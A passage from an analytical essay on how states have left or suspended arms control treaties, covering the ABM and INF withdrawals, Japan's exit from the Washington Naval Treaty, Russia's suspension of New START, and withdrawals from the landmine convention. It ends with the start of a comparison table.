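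The United States had 44 interceptors in place by the end of 2017, 40 of them in Alaska. The system had hit its target in four of six attempts before the withdrawal took effect. By December 2023 it had hit its target in a total of twelve out of about twenty attempts, all of them planned tests. The Pentagon intends to add 20 interceptors of a new type, but not before 2028.

This part of the system might have fitted into an amended treaty. Clinton had proposed 100 interceptors in Alaska, more than twice as many as the United States later deployed. The withdrawal mattered more for the technologies that Article V banned, which had mixed results. The airborne laser shot down a test missile in 2010, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme the following year because it was impractical. A Navy ship first destroyed a target representing an intercontinental missile in November 2020, more than eighteen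 years after the treaty ended.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited testing or deploying these interceptors. In May 2025 Trump put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbital interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. Golden Dome was still the centerpiece of American missile defense planning in 2026, and companies were developing prototype interceptors for it.

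### Whether the exit was worth its cost

Officials who organized the withdrawal still consider it a success. At the Heritage Foundation event *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, one of them said it felt like a reunion and a celebration. They have good arguments. The number of deployed American and Russian warheads kept falling for years after 2002. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, so the threat cited in the American notice materialized, although later than Wolfowitz had expected. Ahlström, who disliked the American reasons for withdrawing, also found that the withdrawal had no negative consequences for the United States.

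However, he wrote within about two years of the exit, when Russia could not afford much of a response. In December 2001 its ministers had rejected calls to put several warheads on their newest land-based missile, the Topol-M. From about 2010 Russia deployed a multiple-warhead successor, Yars, which START II would have banned. The new weapons followed later in the decade. China, which also depends on getting its missiles past American defenses, had about 600 warheads by 2025, roughly twice as many as five years earlier.

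It is uncertain how much of this the withdrawal caused. Work on the glider that became Avangard began in the 1980s, Sarmat replaces an aging Soviet missile, and Wolfowitz had predicted that China would modernize its forces whatever the United States did. Putin also had reasons to blame Washington for weapons he may have wanted anyway. But his explanation is plausible at least for Burevestnik and Poseidon, because they are slow, expensive ways to deliver a warhead and their main advantage is that they avoid missile defenses.

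In 2001 the administration argued that Russia had nothing to fear because the defense would be small. Wolfowitz told the Senate that it would protect against limited attacks, not against the thousands of missiles in Russia's arsenal. Trump's 2025 order calls for a defense against the country's strongest adversaries as well, and no treaty prevents the United States from building one.

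## The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2014 to 2019

On 2 August 2019 the United States left another arms control treaty with Moscow, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Its withdrawal clause was almost the same as the ABM Treaty's, but the grounds for leaving were closer to those Harriman had listed in 1963. The United States accused Russia of secretly building a missile the treaty prohibited.

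### What the treaty banned

The treaty resolved a crisis over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could reach Western Europe (Anderson and Nelson 2019). The Soviet Union began deploying it in the late 1970s, and in 1979 NATO decided both to station new American missiles in Europe and to offer talks. On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. A ballistic missile is a rocket that coasts to its target, while a cruise missile flies under power like an aircraft. Missiles with the same ranges remained legal on ships and aircraft.

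The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). They destroyed the last of these missiles in May 1991, according to NATO's timeline (2019). At first, each country could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites on the other's territory. Each also kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. Inspectors had no right to go anywhere else, and all inspections ended in May 2001. After that, the two governments relied on satellites and other intelligence. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, could meet to discuss complaints.

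### The accusation

In its annual compliance report of July 2014, the State Department declared that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The report did not name the missile or give any evidence. American intelligence had noticed the tests in 2008, and the Obama administration raised them with Russia in May 2013. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect the ratification of New START. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official who led the talks with Russia, explained that analysts knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but that only later tests showed it was meant for ground launch.

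*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2018, gives the fullest public account of the alleged violation. The treaty let a party test a missile intended for ships or aircraft at long range from a fixed launcher on land, and test a short-range ground missile from a mobile launcher. Coats said that Russia first flew the missile, which it called the 9M729, well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

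The American case therefore depended on showing that the same missile flew in both sets of tests, but the United States never published the data behind that conclusion. It said it had privately given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's designation for the launcher vehicle. Coats suspected that Russia was asking for more detail to learn how the United States had detected the tests.

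Russia did not admit that the 9M729 missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017. Russia then described it as an improved version of the Iskander, a permitted short-range missile, and said it had flown less than 480 kilometers in its longest test. According to Russia, the missile's extra length held a larger warhead and guidance system.

The Obama administration wanted to keep the treaty and bring Russia back into compliance. The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. Between those meetings, an American general confirmed that Russia had deployed the missile. In December 2017 the Trump administration added economic measures against companies that worked on the missile and began research on an American equivalent, promising to stop both if Russia complied. The White House later counted more than 30 meetings on the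 subject over nearly six years.

### What outsiders could verify

On 23 January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile container to journalists and foreign military attachés, but NATO countries stayed away. SIPRI notes that it is unclear whether either contained a 9M729. Even displaying a real missile would not have shown its range, which the treaty defined for cruise missiles as the distance covered until the fuel runs out. That distance depends partly on altitude and flight path.

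A week earlier, at talks in Geneva, Russian diplomats had reportedly offered to demonstrate the missile if the United States would show that its missile defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Andrea Thompson, who led the American delegation, replied that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range and that Russia had to destroy it. She was only partly right, because experts could have estimated the range by measuring the fuel tank and examining the engine. But Russia would have chosen which missile to show, and if any 9M729 had a forbidden range, the treaty banned them all.

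The circumstantial evidence favors the United States. Russia could have said that the long flights involved a naval missile, but there is no public sign that its diplomats did so, and Coats said they refused to answer questions about them. A Russian newspaper did offer that explanation in October 2014, citing a Defense Ministry source. It said that a naval cruise missile had flown 2,600 kilometers in 2013 from a ground-based platform, which was cheaper than using a ship. The distance is close to the 2,500 kilometers that Western officials later gave as the 9M729's range, according to CSIS's *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations*.

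Other NATO governments accepted the American finding, and in November 2018 the Dutch government told its parliament that it had confirmed the violation with its own intelligence. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at Ukraine 23 times since August and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. If they are right, Russia's claim about the missile's range was false, at least for the version it was using by then.

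### Russia's counter-charges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. One was the use of intermediate-range rockets as targets in missile defense tests. This was the weakest accusation, because the treaty covered only missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and the targets never carried warheads.

Russia also complained about American armed drones, an alleged breach that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov dated to 1999, according to the American Society of International Law. American officials answered that drones, unlike missiles, return from their missions. The treaty's wording supports Russia more than American officials acknowledged, because it defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift and did not say that the vehicle must destroy itself. But the negotiators of 1987 had hardly set out to ban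 reusable aircraft.

Russia's strongest charge concerned the Mk-41 launchers at the American missile defense site in Romania, which began operating in 2016. On warships, the Mk-41 also fires the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range well over 500 kilometers. The State Department said that the land version lacked the software and fire-control equipment to fire it. Russia could not check that from outside, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that the United States might take extra steps to reassure it. The offer in Geneva would have addressed both sides' suspicions, but the launchers were at most a potential violation, whereas Russia had already fielded its missile.

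### Suspending and withdrawing at the same time

On 20 October 2018 President Trump surprised US allies by announcing that the United States would leave the treaty. Germany led an effort to delay the exit, according to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in return NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach.

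After the 60 days had passed, the United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019, citing Russia's material breach and customary law. On the same day, it gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV, citing extraordinary events "arising from Russia's continued noncompliance". *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) quotes both statements.

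Suspension had immediate effect. In March the Pentagon said it would start making components for ground-launched cruise missiles, work it acknowledged would have been inconsistent with the treaty before 2 February. In 2002, by contrast, the United States waited until its notice period under the ABM Treaty had ended before building silos in Alaska. A state that can cite another party's breach can thus avoid most of the wait that a notice period is meant to impose.

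A drawback of suspension was that it arguably also freed Russia from the ban it was accused of breaking, because under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention suspension releases both sides from performing the treaty towards each other. President Vladimir Putin announced on the same day that Russia was suspending the treaty too. Article 72 also bars the parties from obstructing the treaty's return during a suspension. That may be one reason the United States did not fly a banned missile before August, though it may not have had one ready.

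A claim of breach can also be challenged. Russia denied the breach, and no court or inspector could settle the dispute. The Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice before a state suspends a treaty on this ground, but the United States gave 60 days. The objection about notice carries limited weight, because the United States is not a party to the convention and had been complaining to Russia for more than five years.

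Withdrawal avoided these problems because the clause was self-judging. It also avoided the question of whether the treaty had become multilateral, which a lawyer could have argued because other Soviet successor states were parties alongside Russia. If the treaty was multilateral, the United States could have suspended it over a breach but not terminated it alone.

The American claim fitted the clause better than most. The Western draft of 1962 was meant to cover secret violations by the other party, and this violation clearly concerned the treaty's subject. It was less clear that the violation had jeopardized supreme interests. Early in 2017, Defense Secretary James Mattis had told the Senate that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage. But by January 2019, Western officials counted four Russian battalions with nearly 100 missiles.

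Like Bush, Trump could leave without a vote in Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* explains. He also had some support in law for the suspension, because the defense act for 2019 expressed Congress's view that Russia's conduct legally entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. Democrats in both chambers responded to the exit with bills to block money for the new missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*.

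### Whether leaving rewarded the violator

Russian leaders had wanted to leave the treaty long before 2014. In 2005 Defense Minister Sergei Ivanov reportedly asked his American counterpart how the United States would react if Russia withdrew, according to Brookings. Two years later he told the next American defense secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Deep Cuts' *INF Treaty Compliance* explains that Russian critics thought the treaty unfair because several of Russia's neighbors had such missiles, while none of America's neighbors did.

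Russia could have used the withdrawal clause, and with missiles spreading around its borders it would have had at least as good a case as the United States had in 2001. Coats believed that Russia stayed in the treaty to keep the United States constrained while Russia built a banned force. Cheating in secret also spared Russia the blame for ending the treaty. Withdrawing openly would have given up both advantages, so the right to withdraw did little to discourage the breach.

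Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned Congress in 2014 that Russia might welcome an American withdrawal and that the United States should make Russia bear the political consequences of ending the treaty alone. Other critics wanted the United States to stay in and pressure Russia with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. They pointed out that Russia already had a missile to deploy and the United States did not.

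The administration replied that it could not be the only country bound by the treaty. It could also argue that Russia had moved from testing the missile to deploying it during five years of American patience. But the exit gave Russia what it had apparently wanted since 2005, and Moscow could now blame Washington for destroying the treaty. The 60-day delay limited that damage. European governments had been dismayed in October, but by February NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, announced that all the allies supported the withdrawal. German Chancellor Angela Merkel blamed years of Russian violations, although she complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty made for Europe and left the Europeans "sitting there".

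### China, the power outside the treaty

The formal notice cited only Russia, but in October Trump had also cited China as a reason to withdraw. China had never been a party, and according to the White House it had more than 1,000 missiles in the banned range. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

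The treaty had made sense as a bargain between two countries while they were the main owners of such missiles. As other states built their own, the treaty put both parties at a growing disadvantage because it did not restrict their rivals. In 2007 Russia proposed opening the treaty to all countries, and the United States joined it in a statement of support at the United Nations, but no other state signed up. China still opposed the idea in 2019, understandably, since it relied mainly on land-based missiles and would have had to destroy most of its force while the United States kept similar weapons at sea and in the air.

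American strategists disagreed about how much the treaty hurt the United States in Asia. Supporters of leaving said that Chinese missiles threatened American air bases in the region and that the Navy's ships already had too many other tasks, so land-based missiles in Japan or the Philippines would help. Opponents answered that the Pacific has far more water than land within range of China, and doubted that any ally would accept the missiles.

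Concern about China probably explains the timing of the exit better than the Russian violation does. The United States had known about the violation for years, and at the end of 2017 it was still promising to give up its own missile research if Russia complied. One change before October 2018 was the appointment of John Bolton as national security adviser that April. In 2014, Bolton and John Yoo, a co-author of the Justice Department's 2001 opinion on the ABM Treaty, had argued that the INF Treaty was obsolete even before Russia cheated. Russian compliance would not have limited China's missiles. Still, the administration formally offered to stay if Russia destroyed the 9M729, and without the Russian violation it would have had much more trouble winning over its allies.

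Under the broad reading the United States used in 2001, the growth of China's arsenal could have counted as an extraordinary event by itself. By relying on Russia's breach instead, the United States put the blame on Russia and was also able to suspend its own obligations.

### How quickly each side moved

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a Tomahawk cruise missile from a ground-based launcher in California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometers. The Pentagon had planned the test since at least March. In December, it tested a ballistic missile.

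The short interval shows that the United States had prepared, but most of that work was lawful. The treaty banned production and flight tests but not research, which the United States had begun openly in 2017, and the suspension allowed it to make components from February. The test also required little new technology. A country can return quickly to a weapon that is banned only on land, and the treaty had always allowed Tomahawks at sea. The United States had also deployed a ground-launched version in Europe in the 1980s before destroying it under the treaty.

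The test also embarrassed the United States because the missile was fired from an Mk-41 launcher. American officials said the launcher was not the same system as the one in Romania, but Putin cited the test as support for Russia's old complaint about the Romanian site. The test did show that a land-based Mk-41 could fire a cruise missile if the right equipment was added.

Fielding a weapon took the United States much longer. On the day the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that U.S. missile programmes were "in the early stages" because the United States had complied with the treaty, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The Army first sent Typhon, a truck-drawn launcher for Tomahawks and other missiles, abroad in April 2024, almost five years later. It went to the Philippines, which again suggests how much China had mattered. Russia had already deployed the 9M729 more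 than two years before the treaty ended.

In February 2019, Putin offered not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region before the United States did. The offer required little of Russia because it did not account for the 9M729 missiles that Russia had reportedly already deployed, and NATO did not consider it credible. In December 2021, Russia proposed an agreement with the United States under which neither country would station such missiles where they could strike the other's territory, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* notes.

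Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. The United States had announced in 2024 that it would send long-range weapons to Germany for limited periods, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025) reports that Moscow cited plans to station Typhon and the hypersonic Dark Eagle missile in Germany from 2026.

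By then Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its range at around 3,500 kilometers with several warheads. He also cites the American government's statement that Russia developed it from the RS-26, a missile it had tested while the treaty was in force. The RS-26 flew about 2,050 kilometers in two of its tests and about 5,800 in another. The treaty classed a new ballistic missile by its longest flight, so that one test made the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, which the treaty did not ban. Russia thus prepared for the end of the treaty both by violating it and by using a loophole that had worried American senators in 1988. The State Department never declared the RS-26 a violation.

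In September 2026 the head of Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian brigade equipped with Oreshnik missiles was deployed in Belarus (Terajima, 2026, *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). From there the missile could reach most of Europe. By then Russia had used it in three known attacks on Ukraine, all without nuclear warheads and with little damage.

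## Leaving without pleading supreme interests

Some states have left arms control treaties, or stopped carrying them out, without claiming that extraordinary events had jeopardized their supreme interests. Japan ended the naval limits of the interwar years under a clause that required two years' notice but no explanation. Russia suspended New START in 2023, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. The treaty expired three years later. Five NATO members left the 1997 landmine convention in 2025 and 2026 under a clause that requires an explanation and prevents a state from leaving while it is at war.

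### Japan gives notice, December 1934

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to end a battleship-building race. It allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japanese strategists doubted that Japan could win a Pacific war with three-fifths of the American tonnage. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the ratio once the Americans and British agreed to limit fortifications on Pacific islands.

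Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives the exit terms in Article XXIII. The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five parties and obliged them to meet in conference within a year.

Until the end of 1936 no party could leave in peacetime. A government could call a conference if, in its opinion, a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. This condition was self-judging, like the one Harriman and Gromyko agreed on in 1963, but it entitled the government only to a discussion, because any amendment needed every party's consent.

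Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest date it allowed. Finke places the notice at the end of a "24-year period", which cannot be right, because Japan gave it less than thirteen years after signing and the whole treaty lasted just under fifteen years.

Japan's formal letter, reprinted in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cites Article XXIII and gives no reasons. Japan volunteered reasons in a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Saito explained that his government wanted to end the system of ratios and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which would have spared it the blame, but none agreed. Saito added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement".

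That assurance was misleading, whether or not Saito knew it. Two months earlier, the Japanese naval staff had ordered the design of a battleship that far exceeded the treaty's limits. The other parties would therefore have learned little about Japan's plans even if the treaty had included a duty to explain withdrawal, like the one the NPT later introduced.

Cordell Hull replied in the US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) that he regretted Japan's decision to leave, but that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936, which left two years for negotiation.

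The required conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning fleets of equal size, which the Americans and British refused. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the navy was doing its job when it opposed limits it thought dangerous. He blames Japan's flawed civil-military relations, which let the navy's view prevail over diplomacy. But the other powers did not try very hard to save the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that President Franklin Roosevelt sent an admiral and a senior diplomat to London instead of his cabinet secretaries. He had already persuaded Congress in 1934 to approve more than a hundred new ships over eight years. Japan's notice released every party from the treaty, so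 its rivals also gained freedoms they wanted, including the United States' freedom to fortify its islands.

### What the navies did during the two years

The treaty prohibited building or acquiring oversized battleships, but not designing them. According to Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), a specialist history by an enthusiast, a Japanese admiral had sketched a 62,000-ton ship in 1929. Work on 46-centimeter (18.1-inch) guns began in April 1934. That October the naval staff asked for a ship with at least eight of them and a speed of 30 knots, and the designers produced their first official plan in March 1935. Japan laid down the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, ten months after the limits ended, and a sister ship the following March. Each displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit.

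Japan had also designed ships that complied with the treaties but were prepared for looser limits. Warship Projects describes how the navy designed its Mogami-class cruisers for 6-inch guns, intending to replace them with 8-inch guns later.

Other governments had some warning. An essay on the naval history site NavWeaps reports that in 1936 the American naval attaché in Tokyo learned of Japanese designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. According to the essay, he also quoted secret testimony in which a navy minister told Japan's parliament that a period without treaties would let Japan build ships suited to its own needs, giving it "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality". Japan's delegates in London had demanded numerical equality. Japan's navy hid the size of the new guns by giving them a false designation, and American photo analysts did not identify them correctly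 until February 1944.

Britain and the United States also used the interval. The 1930 London treaty had postponed the laying of new battleship keels until after 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Navy General Board, another enthusiast site, reports that Britain approved a schedule for ten new battleships in January 1936. In July the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, told the House of Commons that work on the first two would begin as soon as the treaty allowed, according to Papers Past's *Naval Building* (1936). The Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937) reported that Britain laid both keels on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. The United States laid down the *North Carolina* that October, according to History of War's *North Carolina class battleships*.

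France and Italy were less careful about the limits, although neither had given notice. In October 1934 Italy began two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons but that displaced more than 40,000. A year later France laid down the *Richelieu*, which by the usual count put France over its limit for new tonnage before 1937.

Britain, the United States and France tried to preserve some limits without Japan. In March 1936 they agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the smaller guns by April 1937. Japan did not, and the Americans gave the *North Carolina* 16-inch guns. In 1938 the three governments raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 because Japan would not say what it was building.

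Japan gained no head start from ending the treaty. Britain commissioned the *King George V* in October 1940, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, and the United States commissioned the *North Carolina* in April 1941. Japan's *Yamato* followed that December. Because the treaty's limits ended for all parties on the same day, after two years' warning, the others could plan to lay their first keels then. Japan kept an advantage in size, since its rivals did not know how large a ship they had to match. The U.S. Naval Institute judges that Japan wasted money on the *Yamato* class and neglected the intelligence and antisubmarine work that might have saved its fleets.

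A requirement to plead supreme interests would hardly have kept Japan in the treaty. Japan could have cited Roosevelt's building programme, which was recent, large and plainly related to naval limits. The treaty's minimum term mattered more, because it probably delayed Japan's exit by several years, though it did not change the decision to leave. An influential group of admirals had opposed the ratio since 1922 and dominated the navy after 1930, yet the treaty could not lawfully end before 31 December 1936, and Japan laid no battleship keel before then.

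### Russia suspends New START, February 2023

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty also provided for inspections, twice-yearly exchanges of data and notices of missile launches. It contained the usual supreme-interest clause, which required three months' notice of withdrawal.

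On 21 February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing, and it did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had refused to resume them in 2022. In January 2023, the United States declared Russia in non-compliance for this refusal.

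The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Russia had to rely on general treaty law. Johnson (2025) notes in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that Russia based its case partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances, which lets a state suspend a treaty on the same grounds as it could leave. Russia's foreign ministry said that the United States' open hostility and pursuit of Russia's "strategic defeat" had transformed the conditions under which the two countries signed. Russia also accused the United States of breaching the treaty by removing about a hundred converted launchers and bombers from the count in ways that Russia could not verify.

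The argument from changed circumstances is weak. Russia and the United States had negotiated nuclear limits for decades because they were rivals, so they could foresee renewed hostility. That hostility also did not radically transform the obligation to stay within the limit of 1,550 warheads. Russia's argument about inspections was stronger. Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a Russian bomber base, in December 2022, and Putin said that Western countries had helped Ukraine attack such bases while the United States asked to inspect them. But a state cannot invoke Article 62 if its own breach caused the change, and Russia had caused this one by invading Ukraine.

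The Yugoslav case that Müllerson cited during the ABM debate shows that a withdrawal clause does not by itself defeat Russia's claim. But the suspending party in that case was responding to a war in the other party's territory, whereas Russia was responding to the consequences of its own war.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and held that Russia remained bound. It responded with countermeasures, which international law allows against a state in breach if they are proportionate and reversible. During 2023 it stopped sharing detailed data on its forces, stopped notifying Russia of their movements, and stopped admitting Russian inspectors. It had suspended the INF Treaty as a whole in 2019, but it did not do so with this treaty and kept to the numerical limits.

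Russia had also promised to observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to continue giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Without inspections or data, neither country could use the treaty's own procedures to check the other, as Johnson points out. Each could still monitor the other by satellite. In a report covering 2024, the State Department said it could not confirm that Russia had stayed below the warhead limit throughout the year, and that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year.

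Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal. It took effect at once, without three months' notice, and Russia could reverse it. It ended inspections of Russian bases during the war, while the United States kept observing the limits on its own arsenal. Withdrawal would have freed the United States from those limits, and it could have added warheads faster than Russia because it had more in storage that would fit its existing missiles. The treaty had no provision for suspension, so the United States considered Russia's action unlawful, but this did not prevent it. The wording of the withdrawal clause may have influenced Russia's choice, since using the clause would have meant giving up the whole treaty.

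### New START expires, February 2026

What the suspension had left in place ended when New START's fixed term expired. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Any further binding limits required a new treaty, and Johnson thought the U.S. Senate was unlikely to consent to one.

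In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that he wanted experts to work on a new and better treaty instead of extending the old one. A few days later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would continue to observe the limits as long as the United States did.

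No new treaty was ready to replace New START. Only Russia's conditional promise remained, and it included no inspections or exchange of data. Such promises can last for a while. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 and never brought it into force, but they largely observed its limits until President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Johnson relied on precedents of this kind when he argued, before New START expired, that the United States should keep to the treaty's limits on its own. He would have continued even if Russia exceeded them, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. Without inspections, however, the United States might take longer to notice such an advantage.

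Expiry is the easiest exit for a government to defend. Under New START, both governments could let the limits lapse by doing nothing. Neither had to give notice, cite any events or claim that its supreme interests were in danger, and each could blame the other for the lack of a successor. The burden falls on the state that wants to leave a treaty of unlimited duration, but a fixed term shifts it to those who want the limits to continue.

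### Five states leave the landmine convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention prohibits its parties from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, which a person's presence sets off. More than 160 states had joined by 2025, but Russia, China and the United States had not. Article 20 gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" and does not mention supreme interests or extraordinary events. A departing state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General as depositary and the Security Council, and must fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

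No state had left the convention before 2025. On 18 March that year the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, and two weeks later Finland announced that it would withdraw too. All five countries border Russia. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown sharply since the invasion of Ukraine, and that their forces needed every means of slowing an attack. Russia, which was not a party to the convention, was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine.

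The five governments followed the procedure, and their parliaments approved the withdrawals by wide margins. The three Baltic states deposited their notices on 27 June 2025, and their exits took effect on 27 December. Finland deposited its notice on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, so their exits took effect on 10 January and 20 February 2026.

These states could probably have satisfied a supreme-interest clause too. A neighboring power's invasion of another country is an extraordinary event, and Russia's heavy use of mines links the invasion to the subject of the convention. Critics could object that Russia had never been a party and that these governments knew this when they joined. When Finland joined in 2012, Russia already had a large stock of mines, and Finland still went on to destroy about a million of its own. But a self-judging clause would have left the decision with the departing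 governments, so the lack of a supreme-interest clause made little difference to whether they could leave.

The wartime rule probably did affect when they left. A government stays bound for the whole war if it gives notice after an attack or less than six months before one. States that feared a Russian invasion therefore had a reason to withdraw while they were still at peace, even if they did not yet want mines. When Estonia left, it said it had no current plans to develop, stockpile or use them, but Poland said it would resume production to protect its eastern border.

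The rule's drafters wanted to prevent a state from abandoning the ban in the middle of a war, when the temptation is greatest. They made that unlawful, but in doing so they gave cautious governments a reason to leave earlier than they otherwise might have. Lithuania had already left the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which has the same wartime rule, in March 2025.

Supporters of the ban object that withdrawing states' explanations overstate the military value of mines and understate the harm to civilians, who make up most of the casualties, often years after the fighting ends. They also fear that the withdrawals will weaken the norm for states that face no comparable threat. The convention entitles the other parties to receive the explanations but provides no procedure for contesting them.

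### Ukraine and the rule against leaving in wartime

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed a party to suspend most of its obligations during a war that, in its own opinion, affected its naval security, whereas the landmine convention holds a state to its obligations during a war. The difference reflects the treaties' purposes. The naval limits were a peacetime bargain between rivals, which made little sense once they were fighting. A ban on mines exists mainly to protect people during and after wars, so it would achieve little if a state could drop it when a war began.

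On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky approved a decision to withdraw Ukraine, a party since 2006, from the convention. Because Ukraine was at war following Russia's invasion, under this rule a notice of withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July the government therefore informed the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation instead, citing a fundamental change of circumstances since it had joined.

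Several other parties, including Norway and Switzerland, objected that the convention does not permit suspension. Its first article prohibits the use of mines "under any circumstances", and a state that could suspend the ban during a war could avoid the rule that prevents it from withdrawing during one. The argument from changed circumstances requires a change that the parties did not foresee, but they had foreseen war and written a clause about it. Ukraine could not cite Russia's use of mines as a material breach either, because Russia had never joined the convention.

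Ukraine's case for suspension is much more sympathetic than Russia's was with New START. Ukraine had not caused the change in circumstances it relied on, and its enemy was free to use the weapon that Ukraine had renounced. Defenders of Ukraine's suspension can also cite the right of self-defense, but that right governs when a state may use force, not which weapons it may use. The objectors have the stronger legal argument, even though it leaves a state under attack with less freedom than its neighbors at peace.

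The legal dispute had limited influence on what Ukraine did. In November 2024, eight months before the suspension, the United States had agreed to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines, which the convention forbade it to accept. Because of the wartime rule, Ukraine chose suspension over withdrawal and had no secure legal basis for using mines, but the rule did not prevent their use in the war.

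The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons combines a similar wartime rule with a supreme-interest clause and twelve months' notice. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons, and no party has tried to leave. A party that feared a war would have to give notice at least a year before the fighting began, so it would have a stronger incentive to leave early than under the landmine convention.

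## What the departures have in common and where they differ

The table compares the departures with one another and with Iran's threat to leave the NPT. The entries on motive are judgments from the evidence, because governments rarely give all their reasons.

| Case | Stated reason | Likely motive | Notice | Forbidden work before exit | Response of others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty, 1934–36 | None required; a separate note objected to the ratios | Fleet equality and bigger battleships | Two years, honored | Design only, which was lawful | Regret, a failed conference, new ships | All parties free at once; no head start |
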